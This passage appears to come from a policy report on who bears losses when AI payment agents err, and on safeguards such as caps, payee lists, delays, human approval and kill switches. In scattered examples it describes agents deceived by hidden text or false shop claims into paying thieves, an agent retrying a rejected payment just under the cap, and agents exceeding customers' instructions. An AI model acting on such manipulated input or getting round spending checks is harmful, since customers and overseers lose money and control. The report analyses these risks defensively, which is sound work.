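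The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau's *Electronic Fund Transfers FAQs* give the third reading some support, because they treat a transfer as unauthorized if a hacker steals a customer's details from a company the customer had shared them with. But the thief who altered the plumber's bill never obtained the family's details. In *Agentic AI Payments* (2026), the Consumer Bankers Association, a trade group for US retail banks, calls the second reading a potential trap because sharing credentials with an agent could shift the full loss to the consumer. *Is 2026 the Year of Agentic Payments?*, a law firm's analysis by Klungness, Rosenthal and colleagues, considers the question unresolved.

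Once a family tells the bank that the agent no longer has permission, the family isn't liable for transfers the agent makes after that. Carelessness doesn't increase liability either, so even a customer who writes the PIN on the card keeps the $50 limit. This rule is much more generous to customers than Britain's.

### Cards, and payments without them

The family would probably do better with a credit card. US law limits the cardholder's liability for unauthorized use to $50, and the card networks reduce it to zero. The limit doesn't cover charges by someone with "actual, implied, or apparent authority" to use the card, so whether it applies here is open to argument. But the family may not need to win that argument, because card rules also let customers dispute a charge when the seller never delivered, and the thief never did the plumbing work.

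A chargeback, in which the card issuer takes the money back from the seller's side, is less useful against a false claim about a real product. If a shop falsely tells a runner's agent that a $115 model has replaced the $85 one, and the agent buys it, the runner still receives genuine shoes that match their description. The runner authorized a purchase within the limits, and only the agent read the false claim, so the usual grounds for a dispute don't fit.

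Credit and debit cards give shoppers different grounds to dispute an agent's purchase, according to PYMNTS's *Panel Weighs Who Pays When AI Agents Exceed Consumers’ Instructions* (2026). An agent that picks the cheapest way to pay may therefore give up protection the shopper would have wanted.

If an agent pays in a stablecoin, the payer might lose most of their legal protection. Klungness and colleagues note that Regulation E's protections have not been extended to payments that run entirely on crypto systems. Britain doesn't regulate stablecoins as a means of payment either, according to the UK government's *Modernising Payment Services Regulation Consultation* (2026). The government intends to bring certain stablecoins issued in the UK under payment law, and might later include coins from countries with similar rules. Until it does, that law would probably not cover USDC, which is issued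 by an American company and carries nearly all x402 payments.

### What banks, AI companies and consumer advocates want

In September 2026, NatWest, Bank of America, ING, Capital One, ASB and Commonwealth Bank of Australia set out principles for shopping agents. The banks warned that customers don't know whether they will be protected or whom to ask for help, according to The Express Tribune's *Int'l banks warn AI shopping bots raise scam, fraud and data-privacy risks* (2026). They were also concerned about agents that type card details directly into websites or steer customers toward payment methods with weaker protection.

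The banks want to know when an agent is involved in a payment. They also want a record of what the customer asked for, what authority the customer gave and what happened before and after payment, according to PYMNTS's *Banks Call for Audit Trail From AI Shopping Instructions to Payment Outcome* (2026). Such a record would help honest customers show that an agent had ignored their instructions. It would also help banks avoid refunds, since in both countries the bank has to prove that the customer authorized a payment.

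JPMorgan Chase has gone further and blocks outside agents from its customers' accounts. Hong (2026) reports in *'You don't want rogue agents'* that its chief executive, Jamie Dimon, cited the risk of "rogue agents" on an earnings call in October. RUSI adds that he urged customers to understand the risks of a "liability transfer". According to the Chinese financial news site CFi.CN, Dimon holds that customers who let an outside agent into their accounts must take responsibility for that decision. That matches the second reading of Regulation E, but a court might disagree, and customers who lose money will complain to the bank either way. JPMorgan therefore has a reason to block agents even if it expects to win the legal argument.

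AI companies usually limit their liability by contract. OpenAI's US consumer terms in 2025, for example, capped its liability at $100 or the amount the customer had paid over the previous year, whichever was greater. A family paying $20 a month could recover at most $240 of a $2,000 loss. Many online services also require arbitration and bar class actions, so participants at the Consumer Bankers Association's symposium doubted that many people would pursue small claims. *When an AI agent makes the wrong payment, who carries the loss?* (2026), an article by the British law firm Ashfords, describes how the AI company, the wallet provider, the bank and the shop may each present themselves as minor intermediaries, leaving the customer with contracts that each place responsibility on someone else.

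These contracts cannot waive a consumer's rights under the US law behind Regulation E. An AI company might take on a bank's duties under that law if it gave customers a means of payment, such as a digital wallet, and agreed to make transfers for them.

Some officials want AI companies to cover more of these losses. An enforcement attorney from New York said at the November panel that AI providers should bear the loss when their software exceeds its instructions. In September Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent told Congress that AI labs should not have immunity from liability, according to CFi.CN. The National Consumer Law Center, an advocacy group, has long argued that banks should also refund customers whom fraudsters trick into sending money themselves.

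Making developers pay for every loss would have drawbacks too. The law firm Ashfords gives the example of an agent that pays an invoice matching a purchase order while the buyer is disputing the goods. The developer could hardly have known about the dispute. Ashfords argues that blaming providers for every unexpected result could make useful automation too expensive, while blaming users for every technically permitted payment would make agents hard to trust.

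In April 2026 American Express introduced the first protection from a card scheme for purchases made by agents, according to The Payments Association's *Agentic commerce in UK retail*. It can offer this more easily than Visa or Mastercard because it both runs a network and issues cards, while they depend on thousands of separate banks.

### The law at the end of 2026

The UK is reviewing these rules but has not yet changed them. In March the Financial Conduct Authority said it would consider whether agents' payments require new regulation, according to Payment Expert (2026). In its July consultation, which closed on October 6, the Treasury asked how the standards for consent and the liability for unauthorized payments should adapt, according to the law firm Linklaters. Under the proposals, core consumer protections would stay in legislation, while technical requirements would move into the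 regulator's rulebook, according to A&O Shearman.

The European Union has provisionally agreed on new payment rules that would require banks to refund customers deceived by fraudsters posing as the bank. That requirement would not obviously help a bakery deceived by a thief posing as a mill. The EU's revised product liability law, which applies to products sold from December 9, 2026, treats software as a product. But it covers injuries, damaged property and lost data, not money that an agent sends to the wrong account.

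The US has no federal law that divides these losses among developers, businesses and users. The Consumer Bankers Association considered immediate changes unlikely and suggested private rules like those of the card networks. Courts have given little guidance, and Klungness and colleagues describe AP2's signed mandates as untested before judges and regulators.

### Losses that refunds leave out

Even if every customer got a full refund, many other people could lose money when agents fail at the same time. Suppose a flaw in a purchasing product leads 300 British bakeries to pay a thief £8,000 each instead of the mill that supplies them all. The banks may take five business days to refund the bakeries. Until they do, the mill is short £2.4 million and may miss its payroll, although it never used the product and has no claim on the banks.

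This gap affects how much a developer spends on security. Suppose the flaw has a 1% chance each year of misdirecting $100 million, and the missed payments would cost suppliers and other outsiders a further $300 million. Fixing the flaw costs $2 million a year. If the developer only has to refund its customers, the fix saves it an average of $1 million a year, which is less than the fix costs, even though the average saving for everyone combined is $4 million a year.

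Outsiders can rarely recover such losses in court, because in both Britain and the US someone who suffers a purely financial loss usually can't sue a careless company unless they have a contract with it. After the CrowdStrike outage of 2024, Delta, a customer, sought more than $500 million from the company, and a Georgia judge let most of its case proceed in May 2025. A month later, a Texas judge dismissed a suit by airline passengers, who weren't CrowdStrike customers, ruling that federal airline law barred it.

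A developer also can't pay out more than it has, so one with $50 million has no more to lose from a $500 million failure than from a $50 million one. A participant in the bankers' symposium suggested licensing AI providers and requiring them to post bonds to cover consumers' losses, though others worried about the burden on start-ups.

The Consumer Bankers Association warns that disputes could overwhelm banks if every copy of an agent bought the wrong product. If 200,000 customers of one bank filed disputes and its 500 investigators each closed ten cases a day, the work would take 40 business days. Regulation E normally allows ten, or longer if the bank credits customers while it investigates. At $100 per customer, those credits would total $20 million, which a large bank could afford but a small one might struggle to cover.

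### Whether insurers can cover it

Insurance works best when losses are independent. Suppose an insurer covers 10,000 firms, each with a 1% chance per year of losing $50,000 through its agent. European and British rules require insurers to hold enough money to survive all but the worst year in 200. The table uses an assumed cost of 8% a year for holding this money and leaves out the insurer's other expenses.

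| | Firms fail independently | All firms fail together in one year out of 100 |
|---|---|---|
| Average claims per year | $5 million | $5 million |
| Claims the insurer must be able to pay | about $6.4 million | $500 million |
| Yearly premium per firm | about $510 | about $4,200 |

The average loss is $500 per firm in both cases, but a firm would pay about eight times as much to insure against the shared failure as against the other, and many firms would probably go uninsured.

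Insurers have begun to exclude some of these risks. Since 2023 the Lloyd's of London market has required cyber policies to exclude state-backed attacks that seriously impair a country's ability to function. In January 2026 Verisk, which writes standard policy wording for US insurers, introduced optional exclusions for generative AI in general liability policies. In November 2025 the Financial Times reported that AIG, Great American and W.R. Berkley had asked US regulators for permission to exclude AI risks. An executive at the insurance broker Aon told the newspaper that the industry could absorb a $400 million or $500 million loss at one company, but not an AI mistake that caused 10,000 losses at once.

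Older crime policies may cover a loss from an altered invoice, depending on their wording. Courts reached opposite results for two US companies that lost money after thieves posing as suppliers sent them new bank details. In 2016 a court held that the oil company Apache's policy did not cover its loss, because the thieves' email was incidental to the theft. An Apache employee had phoned to check the new details, but used the number on the thieves' letterhead. In 2018 an appeals court held that American Tooling Center's policy against computer fraud covered its loss of about $834,000.

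Using an agent could change the outcome of such cases. Manipulating software with hidden text looks more like computer fraud than persuading an employee by email does. But an insurance policy that covers only losses caused by deceived employees might not cover those caused by a manipulated agent.

Some insurers sell cover for AI errors. Munich Re has done so since 2018, and the start-up Armilla began offering it through Lloyd's in 2025. These insurers have a reason to test an agent before covering it and to charge less for a safer one. They can also limit their exposure to any single model, although that leaves some of that model's users without cover.

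Governments sometimes step in when insurers withdraw. After IRA bombings in the early 1990s led insurers to exclude terrorism, Britain backed a shared fund, Pool Re, that still covers terrorism today. A similar fund for AI agents would let firms buy cover against failures that hit many firms at once. But if it charged every firm the same premium, firms would have no reason to avoid the model that everyone else uses.

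## Limits, delays and stops: the safeguards

Refunds and insurance determine who pays for a loss, but don't by themselves reduce it. A safeguard can reduce losses by weakening one of the four conditions for a systemic failure. Caps, delays and human approval matter most when nobody can reverse a payment, and automatic stops when a failure spreads quickly. Using a mix of models makes shared weaknesses less common. Fallback plans and oversight of suppliers limit the harm when a service that others depend on fails.

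### The IMF's three layers

Davidovic and Tourpe divide an agent's payment into three layers, with language models belonging only in the first. In that layer, the agent works out what its principal wants, compares offers and drafts a payment. In the second, ordinary software checks the draft against the mandate, the spending limits and the bank's fraud and sanctions rules, then either authorizes it or sends it back to the agent. In the third, a payment system settles the authorized payment without altering it.

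The main argument for this split is that a language model can respond differently to the same input, while a payment system must treat identical orders the same way. Developers can make a model more predictable by lowering its temperature, a setting that controls how much its output varies, but this doesn't guarantee that anyone could later reproduce a particular decision or interpret it in legal terms. After settlement, it may also be too late to correct a bad decision. People still use judgment to set the limits, and AI can still supply fraud warnings to the second layer.

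Davidovic and Tourpe propose the layers as a design principle but do not test it. The best evidence for it comes from experiments on AP2 by Louck and colleagues, in which a payee list and a tight price ceiling blocked every attack that violated those limits.

The second layer can't catch a deceptive purchase that breaks no rule. Suppose a household's agent may spend up to $100 at approved shops. One of those shops falsely claims that the town's water has failed a safety test, and the agent buys a $90 filter that is worth $30. None of the rules concerns water quality, so the purchase goes through.

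Sending rejected drafts back to the agent adds another weakness. If the software refuses a $120 payment, a deceived agent may try again at $99. The software could freeze the agent's access after a few rejections, but this would also lock out agents that made honest mistakes.

### A cap, a payee list and a delay against 100,000 agents

Suppose an attack reaches 100,000 household agents. Half of them receive a fake $500 bill and pay it into the thief's account. The other half buy the $90 filter from a shop on their approved lists and overpay by $60 each. All the payments go out within ten minutes. The bank discovers the fake bills after 40 minutes, but the households don't learn the truth about the filters for weeks.

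On a normal day each agent makes one legitimate payment. Assume that 4% of these payments are above $100 and that 10% go to a payee not yet on the list.

| Safeguard | Lost to fake bills | Lost on filters | Ordinary payments affected each day |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | $25 million | $3 million | None |
| Cap of $100 a day | $5 million | $3 million | 4,000 need approval |
| Approved-payee list | Nothing | $3 million | 10,000 need approval |
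| One-hour delay on every payment | Nothing | $3 million | 100,000 arrive an hour late |
| One-hour delay on payments to new payees | Nothing | $3 million | 10,000 arrive an hour late |

The figure for the cap assumes a thief who knows the limit and asks for $100, since a $500 bill would not go through. The cap also limits the 100,000 agents' total losses to $10 million a day, even if they all fail together. But a thief who went unnoticed for five days could collect the full $25 million.

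The payee list stops every fake bill, as long as the agent can't edit the list and no household approves the thief's account. The delay works only if someone notices the fraud before the payments settle. If the bank took 90 minutes to notice instead of 40, the whole $25 million would settle. An hour's delay wouldn't help a bank that relied on customers to report missing money, because their reports would also come an hour later. The bank would have to notify them while the payment was still pending.

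None of these safeguards prevents the $3 million loss. A $50 cap would block the filter purchase, but it would also block many more honest ones.

Banks can delay only the payments that look suspicious. Since October 2024, British banks have been able to hold a payment for up to four business days if they have reasonable grounds to suspect fraud. An hour's delay makes little sense for an agent that buys one-cent weather forecasts over x402, because each forecast would arrive an hour late. Keeping only a few dollars in that agent's wallet is a better safeguard.

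### Asking a person first

A person can sometimes catch what fixed rules miss. For example, a householder who knows the local water is fine can refuse to buy a filter. Davidovic and Tourpe favor human approval for large or risky payments and point to Singapore's governance framework for agents, which calls for checkpoints requiring human approval.

The main drawback of having people approve payments is the time it takes. If a firm's agent proposes 2,000 payments a day and each takes 30 seconds to check, one manager would need almost 17 hours to check them all. Checking only the 3% above $5,000 would take half an hour, but a thief could then split an $8,000 invoice into two of $4,000. Software that adds up the payments to each payee would catch that.

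People also stop reading requests when nearly all of them are harmless, a problem known as approval fatigue. If one request in 10,000 is fraudulent, someone who sees 20 each working day will meet a fraudulent one about every two years. Attackers can exploit this fatigue, as in 2022, when an intruder got into Uber's systems after repeatedly sending login requests to a contractor's phone until the contractor accepted one. In the example with the fake bills, the payee list would make 50,000 agents ask permission to add the thief's account. If 5% of households approved the request without reading it, the thief would get $1.25 million. The 5% is an assumption, and the real share could be much higher.

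Breeden said in her June speech that relying on a person to check every action by an agent "is unlikely to be realistic" and that finance may need more sophisticated forms of accountability. Industry participants had raised similar doubts with the Bank of England in February, according to *BoE told ‘human-in-the-loop’ model is breaking down as AI scales* (Jakubowski, 2026).

Davidovic and Tourpe add that human approval is not enough when many failures happen in a short time. Twenty bank reviewers, each checking one payment a minute, would need about 42 hours to check the 50,000 fake bills.

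Waiting can also leave other firms short of cash. Say firm A owes firm B $10 million, and B plans to use the money to pay firm C. If A's manager takes two hours to approve the payment, B has to borrow the money or pay C late. At 5% annual interest, a two-hour loan costs only about $114. But if B can't borrow at short notice, C isn't paid on time either.

A slow approval can cost more when prices are moving. If the euro rises 0.3% while an agent waits for approval to buy $10 million of euros, the firm pays an extra $30,000. Davidovic and Tourpe mention both the cash shortages and the weaker protection against price changes, but don't estimate the size of either.

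### Stopping every agent at once

A kill switch can shut off an agent much faster than a team of reviewers can act. Breeden raised the possibility of guardrails similar to circuit breakers or kill switches, which would limit or stop trading across a whole market if faulty AI models caused a crash. An exchange can halt trading because every order passes through it, but agents' payments travel over cards, bank transfers and blockchains, so no single party can stop them all.

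| Who acts | What they could stop | What would continue |
|---|---|---|
| The customer | The customer's own agent | Everyone else's agents |
| A bank | Agents' payments from its accounts, if it can recognize them | Payments from other banks |
| A card network | Card tokens issued to a registered agent | Purchases in which an agent types a card number into a web page |
| A model provider | Every agent that runs on its models | Agents on other models |
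| A regulator | Payments at firms it supervises, if the law gives it that power | Payments abroad or outside regulated systems |

The model provider could respond most directly to a flaw in its own model, but shutting the model down would also stop agents that do harmless work, such as sorting email, and the provider may hesitate for commercial reasons. It might work to let the provider withdraw a faulty version on its own and leave any broader shutdown to a public authority. Davidovic and Tourpe want auditable records and clear authority over kill switches.

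An attacker could trigger a stop deliberately by stealing the credentials that control it or by faking the conditions that set it off. For example, a network might carry a million agent payments a day, averaging $100 each, and halt them for an hour after 1,000 fraud reports. An attacker who opened 1,000 accounts at $5 each and filed a false report from each one could delay about $4 million of payments at a cost of $5,000. Counting only reports that a bank had confirmed would make this harder but would slow the response to a real attack.

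A stop can do damage even without an attacker. According to the Bank of England's *Artificial Intelligence Consortium minutes* (2026), some experts advising the Bank and the Financial Conduct Authority worried that shutting off one system with a kill switch could impede payments across the financial system. Customers' agents might also withdraw deposits sooner if they expected a halt, much as Chinese investors in 2016 sold shares before an expected trading halt.

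Davidovic and Tourpe therefore recommend spreading control over several parties and responding in stages. To counter the fake bills, banks might first delay the affected agents' payments to new payees, then lower those agents' limits, and shut them down only if the fraud continued. Households could still buy groceries from their usual shops during the first stage. However, shutting down an agent doesn't cancel the contracts or x402 payments it has already signed.

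The case for stops is based mostly on trading halts, which have a mixed record. A payment system could first test a stop on a small share of agents to see how much ordinary business it interrupts.

### Telling one agent from another

To stop only the faulty agents, a bank has to know which payments come from them. The Bank of England's Financial Policy Committee says financial firms will need to establish which system started a transaction, whom it represented and what authority it had, according to Business Quarter. Agent identity schemes such as Visa's and Mastercard's help identify the system. If a faulty product accounted for 100,000 of 2 million agents, a bank could block payments from those agents without stopping the other 95%.

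Davidovic and Tourpe describe "know your agent" proposals that would tie each financial agent to a legal entity, much as banks already identify their customers. They also describe ERC-8004, a proposed standard for blockchain registries of agents' identities and reputations.

Banks have a practical reason to want such schemes, since unknown agents are already getting into customer accounts, according to Hale's *US banks have detected unvetted AI agents accessing customer bank accounts* (2026). Britain's Financial Conduct Authority plans a framework that covers agents' identity, delegated authority, accountability and the execution of transactions, according to PYMNTS's *UK’s FCA Plans Regulatory Framework for Agentic Finance* (2026).

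A registered agent can still be deceived, and an agent that logs in with its customer's password may not identify itself. Reputation scores are easy to inflate where transactions cost almost nothing. For example, x402 wallets paid themselves 27 million times.

Registration also takes work, which is harder on small developers. And if shops refuse unregistered agents, an outage at the registry could make them refuse all agents. Shops could reduce that risk by keeping a recent copy of the registry, though the copy would still list any agent that the registry had just removed.

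### Using more than one model

A bank or other firm can also reduce shared weaknesses by spreading its agents over several models. The trading research by Ross and colleagues implied an average correlation between models of just under 0.5. If the correlation is 0.5 and *k* models share the work equally, the variance of their average behavior is (*k* + 1)/(2*k*) times the variance of one model. That is 75% for two models, 67% for three and 55% for ten, and it never falls below 50%, however many models are added.

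The second model therefore provides half of the available improvement. Each further model adds less, but the firm still has to test and monitor it. The correlation comes from simulated trading decisions, so it may differ for fake invoices.

A firm could instead have two models check every payment, but this creates more false alarms. If each model wrongly flags 3% of 2,000 honest payments a day, staff could have almost 120 to review instead of 60.

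Using different sources of information may help more than using different models, since the same false page can mislead two models. A single model that also checked the water company's website would be more likely to detect the false information, unless the attacker had faked that website too.

### Paying by hand

If the agents stop, a firm needs some other way to pay. Suppose a firm's agent makes 2,000 payments a day, and its five trained clerks can each make 40 a day by hand. Together the clerks could make 200 a day, enough for the most urgent suppliers if the firm has decided in advance which ones those are. After a three-day outage, 5,400 payments would be waiting. The agent might clear them within minutes of restarting, but it could pay some bills twice if the clerks hadn't recorded what they had paid.

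Keeping five clerks only for emergencies would be expensive. The firm could give them other work and have them make payments by hand one day a month, so they stay in practice and keep their access to the bank's systems.

Banks face the same problem on a larger scale. Breeden asked whether key firms should have completely separate backup systems, or be able to rebuild their core systems quickly from "bare metal", meaning machines with nothing installed. She also asked whether one institution should be able to take over another's basic functions during a disruption, citing Ukraine's "Power Banking" program, launched in 2022.

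These measures would help with any serious software failure, whether or not it involved AI. But a bank would have to pay for equipment it hopes never to use, and the backup would help little if it had the same fault. A second set of Windows computers running CrowdStrike's software would probably have crashed along with the first.

### Rules for financial firms and their suppliers

In June the Financial Stability Board (2026), an international body that coordinates financial regulation, proposed 12 practices for financial firms that adopt AI. Orrick's *Financial Stability Board publishes report on ‘sound’ AI practices for financial institutions* (2026) groups them into practices for the whole firm, such as board oversight and clear accountability; practices for each AI system, including model choice, performance and human oversight; and practices for cyber and other technology risks.

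The Financial Stability Board warned that people may find it "difficult or impossible" to override or remedy an agent's actions (PYMNTS, *Agentic AI Risk Catches Eye of Financial Stability Board*, 2026). It suggested adapting personnel controls to treat agents as "synthetic employees", which could mean giving each agent a manager and limited access to the firm's systems. The comparison is less helpful for weaknesses shared across firms, because an employee works for one firm, while copies of the same agent may work for hundreds. The suggested practices are non-binding, and the Board took comments on them until July 22.

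Britain also supervises some of the suppliers that financial firms share. The Bank of England warned in November that common technologies and providers are making the financial system more interconnected. Under a 2023 law, the Treasury can designate a supplier as a critical third party if disruption to its services could threaten financial stability or confidence in the system. Regulators can then demand information, assess the supplier's resilience and enforce rules written for such suppliers, according to the UK government's *UK financial system strengthened with new safeguards for major technology providers*.

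The Treasury took a while to use this power. In April 2026 Meg Hillier, chair of Parliament's Treasury Committee, complained that the powers were "sitting unused", the journalist Andy Bruce reported. The first four designations took effect on July 13 and covered Microsoft, Google Cloud, Amazon Web Services and Oracle. On November 17 the Treasury added BlackRock, Bloomberg, Bottomline, Broadridge and Form3 (Wraight, 2026, *Treasury designates BlackRock, Bloomberg and three more firms as critical third parties*).

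The Treasury intends to designate "only a small number" of suppliers, according to HSF Kramer's *HM Treasury makes first designations under UK CTP regime*. National Technology News' *AWS, Google, Microsoft and others considered ‘critical’ tech providers to financial sector* reports that the European Union has designated 19 under a similar law. A longer list would cover more of the services that firms share but cost more to supervise. British regulators are seeking views until January 19, 2027 on how to recover the cost of this oversight, according to Financial News' *Regulators seek views on how to recover cost of overseeing cloud providers* (2026). If suppliers have to pay, banks will probably pay part of the cost through higher prices.

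The FCA's *UK financial regulators to begin overseeing Critical Third Parties announced by Treasury* explains that oversight of designated suppliers covers only the resilience of their services to UK financial firms. Designation doesn't mean that regulators have approved a supplier, and firms remain responsible for managing the risks from their own suppliers. The regime is too new to show whether it prevents or shortens outages.

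None of the nine companies mainly develops AI models, though Microsoft, Google and Amazon sell access to models through their clouds. Regulators oversee that part of the business only if they treat those services as systemic. Breeden wrote in *Response to TSC inquiry report on AI in financial services* (2026) that a specialist AI company could join the list if a failure of its services threatened financial stability.

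The regime covers services that suppliers provide to financial firms, so it would not normally cover an agent that households use to move their savings. The Financial Conduct Authority's guidance of November 2026 is more relevant to such agents. Companies whose agents start transactions, move money or make investment decisions have to work out which of those activities need authorization, according to *FCA sets out expectations for agentic AI in financial services* (Albu, 2026). Some products may need it from launch, while others may need it later as they change.
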